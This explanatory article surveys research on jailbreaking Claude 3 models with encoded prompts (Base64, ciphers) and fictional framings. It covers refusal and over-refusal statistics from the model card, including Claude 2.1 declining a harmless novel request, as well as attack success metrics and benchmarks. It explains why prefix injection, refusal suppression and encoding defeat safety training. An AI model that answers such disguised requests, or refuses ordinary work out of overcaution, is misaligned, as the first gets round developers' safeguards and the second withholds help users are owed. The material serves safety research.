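# Encoded prompts and hypothetical scenarios as jailbreaks of Claude 3 models

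## What are the Claude 3 models, and what counts as a jailbreak?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. Two common kinds change a request's form but not its content. An encoded prompt restates the request in a cipher or a code such as Base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A hypothetical scenario wraps the request in a story, an academic exercise or a what-if question. Researchers tested both kinds against the Claude 3 models, which the American company Anthropic released in 2024.

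### The models

Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) is the model card, or technical description, for the Claude 3 models. The first version, from March 2024, covered three models: Claude 3 Opus, the most capable, Claude 3 Haiku, the fastest and cheapest, and Claude 3 Sonnet, in between. All three accept images and text and reply in text. A June 2024 addendum introduced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which outperformed Opus at a lower cost. An October 2024 addendum introduced Claude 3.5 Haiku and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic kept the same name for the upgrade, so a published result for "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" can refer to either of two models, which differ in how often they refuse.

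Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists every one of these models as retired by December 2026. Requests to a retired model fail.

| Model | Announced | Retired on Anthropic's platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | January 5, 2026 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | March 2024 | July 21, 2025 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | April 20, 2026 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (both versions) | June and October 2024 | October 28, 2025 |
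| Claude 3.5 Haiku | October 2024 | February 19, 2026 |

Opus is a partial exception. Anthropic announced in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026) that paying users of its chat service would keep access to the model and that developers could apply for it. Cloud companies that resell the models set their own shutdown dates. Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)* lists August 23, 2026 for Claude 3 Haiku. Repeating a 2024 experiment on one of the other models will therefore be difficult, and Anthropic counts the loss of models for comparative research among the downsides of retirement.

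### How the models learned to refuse

Training began with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. For Claude 3, Anthropic used public internet text up to August 2023, data from third parties and paid contractors, and data it generated itself. Pretraining gives a model its knowledge and command of language but does not teach it to decline harmful requests.

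That lesson comes from safety training, which relies partly on human feedback. Workers compare a model's alternative answers and pick the one they prefer, and further training makes answers like it more likely. Some workers also do red teaming, which means deliberately trying to get harmful answers from a model so that its developer can find its weak points.

The other part is Constitutional AI, a method that uses written principles in place of much of the work of human raters. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes two steps. First, a model that already follows instructions drafts an answer, criticizes it and rewrites it to remove harmful content. Then reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, makes harmless answers more likely, using harmlessness labels from a model. Humans still supplied the helpfulness labels. Anthropic drew on sources such as the UN's declaration of human rights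 for Claude's principles, and for Claude 3 it added one on respect for people with disabilities.

A Claude 3 model has learned from many examples which requests to refuse, rather than checking each one against a list of banned topics. This learned tendency can be strong for one wording of a request and weak for another.

Anthropic also used classifiers, separate programs trained to spot violations of its usage policy. They read users' prompts as they came in, and when one flagged a prompt, the system added an instruction telling the model to respond more cautiously. If the prompt was especially severe, the system blocked the reply, and repeat offenders could lose their accounts. All the deployed Claude 3 models also had automated detection for prompts about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These safeguards were lighter than the safety classifiers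 Anthropic built later, but they still complicate outside tests, because a researcher who receives a refusal usually cannot tell whether the model would have refused without the added instruction.

### Refusals and over-refusals in the model card

A developer can make a model refuse more harmful requests by making it refuse more of everything. Anthropic therefore measured both kinds of refusal. WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots, supplied toxic and non-toxic prompts. XSTest supplied about two hundred harmless prompts that a nervous model tends to mistake for harmful ones. The addenda give these figures:

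| Model | WildChat, toxic: refused | WildChat, non-toxic: refused | XSTest, harmless: refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.0% | 11.9% | 8.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 93.6% | 8.8% | 36.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 90.0% | 6.6% | 33.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | 96.4% | 11.0% | 1.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | 89.2% | 5.3% | 4.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 88.0% | 4.8% | 2.0% |

Anthropic most wanted to fix over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. The previous model, Claude 2.1, refused 35.1% of the XSTest prompts. Claude 3 Opus refused about 9%, while the smaller Claude 3 Sonnet and Haiku stayed near the old level. Reducing over-refusal can also reduce refusals of toxic prompts, as the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet show most clearly. On WildChat, the October version refused half as many non-toxic prompts as the earlier version, but its refusal rate for toxic prompts also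 fell by seven percentage points.

The models did not refuse between 3.6% and 12% of the undisguised toxic prompts. Some of these responses may be harmless, since a prompt can be toxic in tone without asking for anything dangerous. Still, a jailbreak that succeeds on only a few percent of requests may have had no effect, because the models might have answered those requests without it.

Handling fiction was difficult from the start. Anthropic's examples of corrected over-refusals include a request for help with a science fiction novel, which Claude 2.1 declined on ethical grounds and Opus accepted. Seven months later, Anthropic's red-teamers found that the October models had trouble with harmful requests framed as fiction, roleplay or art. A model that is useful to novelists has to accept fictional requests, so it must judge the content of each one, which is harder than refusing them all.

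### What the card tests, and what it leaves out

The clearest adversarial result in the card comes from prompts that combined a picture with text. Anthropic's staff used them in conversations with the models about subjects such as weapons, fraud and extremism. Opus gave a harmless response to 370 of 378 prompts (97.9%), and Claude 3 Sonnet to 375 (99.2%). The difference between eight failures and three is too small to rank the models.

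Anthropic also had crowdworkers try to provoke harmful answers, then asked which of two models had given the less harmful one. With Opus as the baseline at 50%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet won 52% of the comparisons, the older Claude 2.1 won 55%, and a version trained only to be helpful won 17%. Safety training made a clear difference, but the newer models did not clearly beat Claude 2.1. A win rate does not measure how often either model gives a harmful answer.

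Red-teamers tested the October models across fourteen policy areas in six languages. Anthropic reports that the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet's harm rates were similar to or slightly better than its predecessor's, but does not give the rates. Anthropic also trained both models to resist prompt injection, an attack that inserts instructions meant to change what a model was set up to do.

The card and its addenda give no score on a public jailbreak benchmark and no results for encoded prompts. Anthropic concedes, in a list of known weaknesses, that Claude can "be jail-broken". Almost all the numbers on jailbreaking come from other experiments, so it matters how jailbreaks were counted in them.

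### The definition of a jailbreak

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the definition that best fits this subject. Given a prompt P that asks for something the model was trained to avoid, a jailbreak attack sends a modified prompt, P′, to try to get an on-topic response to P. The model may refuse P′ or give an on-topic answer to P, and any other outcome is classed as unclear.

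A harmless example is a model trained never to give away the ending of a detective novel. P is a request for the murderer's name, and P′ is the same request in Morse code. If the model refuses, the attack has failed, and if it names a culprit, the attack has succeeded. If it replies that it cannot read the code, or discusses another novel, the outcome is unclear. Unclear outcomes matter a good deal with encoded prompts, because a model that cannot decode a request has not resisted it.

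Under this definition, an answer can count as a jailbreak regardless of its quality. One that names the wrong culprit still counts, because Wei and colleagues wanted to know whether the model would answer instead of refusing. They add that the answers often looked informative and accurate, but they did not score them.

A jailbreak also requires that the model would refuse the original prompt, P. Wei and colleagues took 32 requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming material and sent each one unchanged as a control. Claude v1.3, Anthropic's model at the time, answered none of them. The researchers' second set, of 317 requests, included only those that neither Claude v1.3 nor OpenAI's GPT-4 would answer.

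The attacker in this definition has black-box access, meaning they can type prompts and read replies but cannot see the model's internal values or training data. Wei and colleagues also barred the attacker from changing the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) or the record of the conversation. The attacker may send one fixed prompt (a simple attack) or choose each new version of P′ based on earlier replies (an adaptive attack). Wei and colleagues attribute the success of both kinds of attack to two failure modes of safety training: competing goals, and training that doesn't cover all of the model's abilities.

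### Attack success rate

The usual measure is the attack success rate. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define it for one harmful behavior y as

ASR = (1/N) × [c(f(x₁), y) + c(f(x₂), y) + … + c(f(x_N), y)]

Here x₁ to x_N are the N prompts that an attack produces for the behavior, and f(x) is the model's reply to prompt x. The function c is the judge, a person or program that returns 1 if the reply counts as harmful and 0 otherwise. If 12 of 40 prompts get a harmful reply, the rate is 30%.

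In practice the denominator is often something else. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that most published rates give the share of requests for which an attack succeeded, whatever number of prompts that took. The number of attempts allowed per request is the attack budget, and it can swamp everything else. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

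1 − (1 − p)^K

With p at 1% and K at 392, that comes to 98%.

The figure of 392 comes from a real comparison by Huang and colleagues, who reported a success rate of 89% for their own attack on Llama 2, a model from Meta, against 31% for an older method. Their attack drew 392 replies for each request and kept the one that scored as most harmful, whereas the older method drew only one. To measure the effect of repeated attempts alone, Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from a study by Chu and colleagues and sent each one fifty times to a small Llama 2 model, with no jailbreak and with the randomness of the replies increased. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as harmful. Chu and colleagues had measured 31% with one attempt per request, and 88% for the best jailbreak they tried, with about fifty attempts. The two teams used different judges, so the comparison is rough,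 but most of the jailbreak's apparent effect could have come from repeated attempts.

Judges make mistakes too, and a judge's mistakes need not fall evenly on all models. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and e the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. The rate it will report, on average, is

t × α + e × (1 − α)

A judge can be equally accurate on two equally safe models and still report different jailbreak rates for them. Suppose half of each model's replies are harmful. On the first model, the judge catches 90% of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 30% of the rest, so it reports a rate of 60%. On the second, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so it reports 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that their judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely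 for harmful replies, an error the same judges rarely made with other models.

### AdvBench and HarmBench

Two sets of requests recur in tests of the Claude 3 models, and AdvBench is the older. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced it with 500 harmful strings, which an attacker must get a model to reproduce exactly, and 500 harmful behaviors phrased as instructions. Jailbreak studies mostly use the behaviors. Fifty were written by hand, and a language model without safety training produced more in the same style, so the instructions tend to be short and generic. Any reasonable attempt to carry out an instruction counts as a success. Such requests are easy to refuse when sent plainly, and Claude 2 complied with none in a test on 388 of them.

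HarmBench, by Mazeika and colleagues, has 510 behaviors, 400 of them text-only. People wrote these by hand from a summary of four AI companies' usage policies and dropped requests that most users would make for innocent reasons. Of the text behaviors, 200 resemble those in AdvBench, 100 ask for copyrighted text, and 100 are contextual, meaning the request comes with a specific document or set of details to work from.

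The contextual requests ask for more than a search engine can supply. One author spent ten minutes on each of twenty requests from each set, trying to satisfy them with Google, and succeeded for 50% of the AdvBench sample and none of the contextual one. Even so, attacks succeeded considerably more often on contextual requests than on the others. Attacks seldom succeeded on copyright requests, largely because a response to those must contain the actual protected text to count as a success. For the rest, a language model trained to judge responses counts any clear attempt, including computer code that does not run.

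Success rates on AdvBench and HarmBench can therefore differ even when the model and the attack are the same. Mazeika and colleagues also found that changing how much text the model was allowed to write could shift success rates by up to 30% with the simpler judges of earlier studies, which search replies for set phrases. They therefore fixed the length.

Other request sets have a more basic flaw, which is that some of their requests aren't clearly prohibited. The 160 requests from Chu and colleagues include one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten on political activity, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model complied. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) also repeats a warning from statistics that small evaluations leave wide margins of error. In a set of 32 requests, like the one Wei and colleagues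 used for most of their attacks, changing one verdict moves the success rate by about three percentage points.

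## Why does safety training fail to cover every form of a request?

A chat model learns first to continue text, then to follow instructions, and then to decline some of them. In 2023 Wei and colleagues argued that jailbreaks work for two reasons. One is competing objectives, where the training to be fluent and obedient outweighs the training to refuse. The other is mismatched generalization, where a request comes in a form that the model learned to read in pretraining but that safety training did not include, so the model answers it as it would any other question. Until then jailbreaks had circulated mostly as tricks on social media, and this was an early attempt to explain them and to use the explanation to devise new ones.

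### Competing objectives

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Refusals usually open with a stock apology. A jailbreak called prefix injection instead tells the model to open with a phrase of eager agreement. The model complies because the instruction is harmless in itself and training penalizes models for refusing harmless instructions. In pretraining text, a refusal rarely follows eager agreement, so the most likely continuation is an answer. A model that must not reveal the ending of a detective novel might refuse a direct question, yet name the murderer after writing that it would be delighted to help.

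Refusal suppression prompts forbid the words that models usually use to refuse. Because the model is trained to follow instructions, it is less likely to open with those words. Once it has started to answer, it is also less likely to switch to a refusal, because text rarely reverses so abruptly. Role-play prompts exploit both the training to follow instructions and the tendency to continue an answer. They give long instructions for playing a character and often require the character's lines to begin with a set label.

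Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the quantity that training maximizes. Their example is InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose method GPT-4 inherited. In simplified form, its training maximizes

R − β × D + γ × L

R is a reward that approximates human raters' preferences. D measures how far the model's predictions have moved from its predictions before this stage, L measures how well it still predicts pretraining text, and β and γ are weights. Only R trains the model to be safe. A refusal that is very unlikely text does better on R but worse on the other two terms, so even safety training trades safety against fluency. More data or a larger model would not remove this trade-off. However, the formula is OpenAI's, and Wei and colleagues could not inspect the one used to train Claude.

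### Mismatched generalization

Pretraining text includes Base64, Morse code, slang spellings, computer formats and many human languages, and a large model learns to read much of it. Safety training uses a much smaller and less varied set of examples. Wei and colleagues think those examples are unlikely to include anything as unnatural as a Base64 request. If so, the model can follow such a request but has not been trained to refuse one.

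Besides using a code, a prompt can replace a sensitive word with a rarer synonym, break the word into pieces, or translate the whole request. It can also ask for an unusual output format or place the request among several harmless ones. Each of these changes may take a request outside what safety training covered while leaving it within the model's abilities.

### Thirty methods on three models

To test the account, Wei and colleagues built attacks from both principles and sent them to GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. Of the 30 methods they compared, one was the plain request and another altered the system prompt, which Claude v1.3 did not have, so 28 attacks remained for the main comparison. The 32 curated requests included all 16 harmful examples in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and 16 adapted from Anthropic's red-teaming data. Developers had used such examples to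 guide safety training, so it should have been hard to get the models to answer them.

The three researchers labeled the replies themselves because many were encoded or garbled. They followed a written rubric, but they had also designed the attacks they were judging. The table gives the share of the 32 requests that received a harmful, on-topic answer.

| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
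|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Base64 question and answer | 34% | 38% | 3% |
| Request hidden among innocent ones | 44% | 47% | 25% |
| A popular role-play prompt | 75% | 0% | 97% |
| Best combination of techniques | 94% | 84% | 3% |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All but one of the single techniques worked on a minority of requests to Claude v1.3, and the exception worked on 59%. Combinations worked on most requests. The simplest combination joined Base64, prefix injection and refusal suppression, which on their own succeeded on 12, 0 and 5 of the 32 requests. An attacker who tried them one after another would have had at most 17 successes, but using all three in one prompt produced 21. The techniques therefore reinforced each other, as one would expect if some weaken the tendency to refuse and others move the request outside the range where that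 tendency is strong.

By contrast, three of the four role-play prompts failed on every request against Claude v1.3. The fourth, which also dictated a phrase to use partway through the answer, succeeded on three requests, although Wei and colleagues' text reports no successes for any role-play prompt. They cite evidence that Anthropic had trained this model specifically against harmful role-play. As a side effect of the training, Claude v1.3 also failed a harmless control question, whose answer was "unicorn", under two of the four prompts. The training did not protect the model from other kinds of attack.

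The 100% in the last row means that, for every request, at least one of 28 prompts worked. Wei and colleagues call this an adaptive attack, but they sent a fixed list of prompts and did not rewrite any after reading a refusal. An attacker would still have to find which prompt works for a given request.

The researchers had designed their attacks using the 32 requests, so they repeated the three strongest attacks on 317 new ones, which GPT-4 had generated and which they did not look at until they had collected the data. On Claude v1.3, the two combinations succeeded on 87% and 89% of the new requests, each plus or minus three or four points, and the role-play prompt again succeeded on none. At least one of the three attacks worked on 99% of the requests, compared with 96% for GPT-4. If the two combinations failed independently, on 13% and 11% of requests, both would fail on only 1.4%, so 99%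 is about the success rate to expect from trying both.

### What the ablations show

In an ablation, researchers change one part of an attack to see whether that part mattered. The figures are again shares of the 32 curated requests.

| Variant | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Eager opening | 22% | 0% |
| Neutral opening | 6% | 0% |
| Rules against refusal wording | 25% | 16% |
| The same rules, inverted | 0% | 0% |
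| Base64 question and answer | 34% | 38% |
| Base64 question only | 9% | 0% |
| Base64 answer only | 6% | 3% |
| Base64 question, no instructions | 16% | 3% |

When a plain greeting replaced the eager opening, successes on GPT-4 fell from seven requests to two. Apparently, an attacker gains little by dictating the first words of a response unless a refusal would not follow them. A difference of five requests is weak evidence, though, and the comparison is uninformative for Claude v1.3, which refused both versions every time.

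An inverted version of the rules, which encouraged the model to apologize and add disclaimers, was about as long and detailed as the original. It succeeded on no requests with either model, while the original succeeded on eight with GPT-4 and five with Claude v1.3. A long list of rules therefore does not get a model to answer simply by distracting it.

The Base64 results do not show whether encoding the question matters more than encoding the answer, although Wei and colleagues concluded that it does. The two methods differed by one request on each model, in opposite directions. Encoding both the question and the answer was far more effective than encoding either alone.

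Claude v1.3 refused 31 of the 32 requests when only the question was in Base64, and it answered the harmless control correctly in the same format. It could evidently read Base64 and still refuse, so it is too simple to say that this model never learned to refuse encoded questions. Its refusals failed on a large scale only when the answer also had to be in Base64. Wei and colleagues suggest that this is because whether a model refuses depends partly on the opening it has already written, which encoding changes. Prefix injection also works by changing the opening. Base64, their leading example of mismatched generalization, therefore seems to involve competing objectives as well, at least on Claude. It could still be classed as mismatched generalization if the gap is in the output, since safety training presumably contained no refusals written in Base64.

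### Evidence from models with known training data

Wei and colleagues inferred all this from the models' replies. Neither company had released its safety data, and the researchers acknowledge that their confirmation is indirect. Such reasoning can become circular when the only evidence of what safety training covered is which attacks worked and which failed. They could cite Anthropic's own publications for role-play but had nothing comparable for Base64. A proper test requires a model whose training data the researcher controls.

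*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured which jailbreak prompts worked on each of a set of models, then correlated the results between pairs. The correlation was 0.256 lower for pairs trained on different safety examples in otherwise identical runs than for pairs trained on the same safety examples in different runs. The choice of safety examples therefore affects which prompts succeed. Nearly all of the difference came from one collection of prompts, WildJailbreak. On jailbreaks written by people, the models with different safety examples agreed slightly more than the comparison pairs did. The test covered three base models and only one alternative set of safety examples.

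Safety training on some forms of a request can even make a model more vulnerable to others. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) concerns prompts that break off partway, which a model tends to complete. After safety training on three types of incomplete prompt, a model became more vulnerable to most of the types it had not been trained on. It seems to have learned the surface features of its examples rather than what made them harmful.

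Languages offer a larger natural test because some are common in pretraining data and others are rare. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three small open models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages such as English and Chinese, and 43.9% in six languages that are scarce on the web, including Swahili and Khmer. They refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in those six, so they were still answering normally rather than failing at random. These results fit mismatched generalization, in which a model's ability to answer extends further than its tendency to refuse.

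The same researchers found that signals inside the models still separated harmful from harmless requests in unfamiliar languages, but more weakly, and often not strongly enough to trigger a refusal. They therefore dispute the common explanation of the pattern, that models fail to recognize harm in such languages. Wei and colleagues' account does not distinguish a model that fails to detect the harm from one that detects it and answers anyway.

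Broad training can close much of the language gap. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports safety training in 44 languages and testing in 60. After training, the attack success rate for the 16 languages not used in training was at most 1.2 percentage points higher than for the other 44. Safety training therefore does not need to include every form of a request. How well it carries over to a new form probably depends on how similar that form is to those used in training, and a new language is more similar to the 44 training languages than a cipher is.

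Results on variety among jailbreaks support the same conclusion. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) compares a model trained on one source of jailbreaks with a model trained on several. The model trained on several sources resisted two unseen methods better, although it also had more examples, about 80,000 against 63,000. In *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025), by contrast, a model that learned to reason about safety from only plainly worded harmful requests resisted several unfamiliar attacks well. It did less well on WildJailbreak, so plain examples gave only partial protection.

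A more direct approach is to train for invariance, so that the model's reply stays the same when a request is reworded but its intent is unchanged. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) treats a jailbreak as a failure of this property. The method pairs 100 harmful requests with disguised versions and trains the model to give each disguised version the refusal it gives the plain one. The test used 100 different requests with the same kind of disguise, so it measures whether the training carries over to new topics but not whether it carries over to new forms, which is where Wei and colleagues located the problem.

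### Evidence on the opening words

Later experiments support the idea that a refusal depends heavily on how it begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested 330 harmful instructions on open models, which let the researchers write the start of each reply. A version of Llama 2 without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers began its reply with a short apology and the start of a refusal, the rate fell to 2.1%. The model had learned from ordinary text that people who begin by declining go on to decline.

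When Qi and colleagues started the replies of safety-trained models with the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%. They found that safety training had changed the models' predictions mostly at the first few tokens, which they call shallow safety alignment. This shallowness explains why a model that has been steered past its usual opening rarely refuses later in its reply. That tendency is the second half of Wei and colleagues' explanation of prefix injection.

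This weakness is not permanent. Qi and colleagues trained a model on examples that begin harmfully and then change to a refusal, and it became more resistant to several attacks. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that writes an assessment of the request before committing to a decision. In that model, the effects of safety training spread across the assessment and peak around the decision, instead of clustering at the first word. Wei and colleagues thought resolving competing objectives might require abandoning the sequence of pretraining followed by fine-tuning. Both methods reduce the problem within that sequence, though neither removes the trade-off in the training formula.

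### Does greater capability open new weaknesses?

The Base64 attack rarely worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo because the model could not read Base64 well enough. It succeeded on one request in 32, the same rate as plain requests. Only 6% of the replies were refusals, while 91% were unclear, and the model also failed the "unicorn" question in Base64. The strongest combinations all included Base64, so they failed for the same reason. GPT-4, the stronger model, was more vulnerable to Base64 but less vulnerable to role-play prompts.

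Wei and colleagues therefore predicted that each gain in ability would bring new ways around refusals unless safety training kept pace. They suggested ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher, as a candidate. GPT-4 could not follow it reliably (62% of its replies were unclear), but a successor might.

The prediction has held for some ciphers. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an attack that works on later GPT-5 models and Gemini 3, which can learn a cipher from the prompt and communicate in it. The same attack produced only gibberish on GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that more capable Claude models also lose less of their ability than weaker ones when a jailbreak makes them work in encoded text.

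The ability to decode ROT13, which was supposed to create the weakness, can also help a model refuse. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a method for teaching a model the text of its safety rules and training it to reason about them before replying. In one example, chosen by OpenAI, the model o1 receives a harmful request in ROT13, decodes it in its reasoning, recognizes the attempt to trick it, and refuses. OpenAI also reports that o1 did better on many safety tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and its own earlier GPT-4o, and that the training generalized well to unfamiliar situations. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) similarly concludes that models given ordinary refusal training have relevant knowledge they do not use, and that reasoning brings it out. Its method still fell short of the best alternatives on some unfamiliar attacks.

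Larger studies of model size give mixed results. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) found that size alone did not reliably help models without safety training resist attacks. On one spam-detection task, a model with 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) was easier to fool than one about a fiftieth of its size. But among safety-trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the larger ones consistently resisted better. The attacks in these tests added strings of optimized or random characters to a prompt, so the results provide little evidence about codes or stories.

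*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) used language models as attackers in more than 600 pairings with target models. More capable targets were generally harder to jailbreak, and more capable attackers succeeded more often. It forecasts that a human attacker of fixed skill will succeed less often as models improve. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found almost no overall relation between size and vulnerability among small models (a correlation of 0.11). But the larger ones tended to be more vulnerable to two attacks that use meaningful text (correlations of 0.44 and 0.50), perhaps because they follow such prompts better.

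These findings are compatible with a narrower version of the prediction. The average success rate of many attacks can fall even as a new kind of attack becomes possible, because a more capable model usually also receives more and better safety training. *SoK* (2026), a survey with its own experiments, credits recent gains mainly to better data, several stages of safety training and red teaming. In its test, two older models trained directly on HarmBench, the set of requests used for measurement, improved but stayed well behind newer models, so exposure to the test questions alone does not explain the progress. Wei and colleagues were right that scale alone does not make models safe. However, their evidence that the set of weaknesses grows steadily came from a single step, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4, and developers' later safety work has offset at least part of any such growth.

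### Safety-capability parity

Wei and colleagues proposed safety-capability parity as the remedy, meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that cannot decode Base64 will pass a Base64 request to a model that can, and human raters have the same difficulty with text they cannot read. The argument is plausible, but they did not build or test such a mechanism. Their experiments show that the safety training of 2023 fell short, but not that parity would be enough.

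*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) gives mathematical support for the claim that weaker filters have limits. In the attack it describes, an instruction is hidden in a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic device that is quick to make and slow to open. A model with enough computing time can open the puzzle and follow the instruction, but a much faster filter cannot tell the prompt from an innocent one. The paper proves that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and an attacker for which every such filter fails. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles are secure and uses an artificial model. It shows that no fast filter can work for all models, but does not establish how well one works for a particular model such as Claude.

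Another theorem in the same paper suggests that parity is not a complete solution. When it is hard to tell from an answer whether it is harmful, a filter on the model's output can fail even if it has more computing time than the model. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety has to come partly from inside the model and cannot rest on filters that check only its prompts and answers.

Wei and colleagues made a related suggestion, that developers might have to build in human values from pretraining onward. Early evidence on a version of this idea is discouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes adding documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI between pretraining and later training. The documents affected behavior in situations close to their content, but the effect disappeared in ordinary chats and in tasks where the model acted as an agent. Later-stage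 training looks more promising. Another post on OpenAI's alignment blog reports that rewarding broadly beneficial traits in realistic conversations improved behavior well outside the training examples and made the models harder to steer toward harm with adversarial prompts.

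## How does an encoded prompt get past a refusal?

An encoded prompt puts a request into a form the model can still read but is less likely to refuse. In experiments from 2024, well-known codes failed completely against the stronger Claude 3 models when the requests were short and plainly harmful. Random codes taught in the prompt, and long series of different codes, worked on most requests.

### How Base64 works

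Base64 writes data in ordinary characters so that it can pass through systems that accept only those, as older e-mail systems did. *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006) gives the standard procedure. A computer stores each letter of English text as a byte, a group of eight bits (zeros or ones). Base64 takes three bytes at a time, regroups their 24 bits into four groups of six, and replaces each group with one character. Six bits can represent 64 different numbers, so Base64 uses 64 characters: the capital and small letters, the ten digits, and the plus and slash signs.

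The word "cat" fills three bytes exactly:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Letters | c, a, t |
| Bytes of eight bits | 01100011 01100001 01110100 |
| The same bits in groups of six | 011000 110110 000101 110100 |
| Each group as a number | 24, 54, 5, 52 |
| Each number as a character | Y, 2, F, 0 |

So "cat" becomes "Y2F0". If the last group of a text has fewer than three bytes, the encoder adds zeros and marks the missing bytes with equals signs.

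The six-bit groups cut across the boundaries between letters, so a word's encoding depends on its position in the text. "cat" alone becomes "Y2F0", but "a cat" becomes "YSBjYXQ=", which does not contain "Y2F0". A program that searches prompts for a forbidden word will therefore miss the encoded version, and adding one encoded spelling to its list will not solve the problem. Base64 has no key, so anyone can reverse it. Josefsson warns that it hides information only visually, and that people have revealed passwords because they did not realize this.

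A chat model without tools has no decoding program to run, so it can read a code only as well as its training allows.

### Too easy and too hard

For an encoded prompt to succeed, the model must decode the request well enough to answer it, and its refusal must fail to react. Let d be the chance that the model decodes the request well enough, and r the chance that it refuses once it has done so. The chance of success is then

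d × (1 − r)

As a code gets harder, the model tends to become less likely to decode a request (d) and less likely to refuse the requests it decodes (r). Suppose, with invented figures, that a model decodes 95% of harmful requests in an easy code but refuses 98% of those. The attack succeeds about 2% of the time. With a harder code, the model might decode 60% and refuse only 20% of those, so the attack succeeds 48% of the time. With a very hard code, it might decode only 5% and refuse none of those, so the attack succeeds 5% of the time and otherwise produces nonsense. The most effective codes are of intermediate difficulty, and the best level depends on the model.

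Some attacks also require the reply to be encoded. The model has to write in the encoding as well as read it, which lowers d but may also make a refusal less likely. Base64 worked on Claude v1.3 mainly when both the question and the answer were encoded.

### Which ciphers could the models read?

The simplest classical cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of three, "cat" becomes "fdw". A computer program handles all 25 shifts equally well, but language models do not. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), GPT-4 decoded at least half of the test sentences for the three shifts most common on the internet (1, 3 and 13) and fewer than 3% for every other shift. GPT-3.5 decoded 21% with a shift of 13 and none with any other. A shift of 13, called ROT13, is common because people on internet forums use it to hide puzzle answers and spoilers.

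Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, ran a similar test on Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 and a Llama 3.1 model, and had them work through each word letter by letter. Accuracy generally fell as the number of steps along the alphabet grew, counting in whichever direction was shorter. It rose again at 13, the shift that needs the most steps, presumably because the models had seen it so often. The models also did much better when the answer was a common word such as "mariner" than a meaningless string. GPT-4's accuracy was 70% for common words and 26% for meaningless strings, and the other two models showed similar trends.

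Decoding is therefore partly calculation, partly memory and partly a guess at the likely text. Guessing helps an attacker because a harmful request is usually an ordinary sentence, whose words help predict one another.

*Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) gives the most detailed figures on how well a Claude 3 class model decodes ciphers. The researchers gave five models texts in nine ciphers and asked only for the decoded text. The June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded more of them than the other four. Scores ran from 0 to 1 and averaged three measures of accuracy. On harmless texts, the model scored 0.99 for the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter by three places, 0.98 for Morse code and 0.96 for Atbash, which reverses the alphabet. It scored 0.12 for the Vigenère cipher, which changes the shift from letter to letter.

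No model could be expected to break AES or RSA, two modern encryption methods, so the score of 0.07 on both amounts to failure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored no higher on Bacon's cipher, which is simple but rare. Maskey and colleagues point out that Bacon's cipher also makes a text about eight times as long in tokens.

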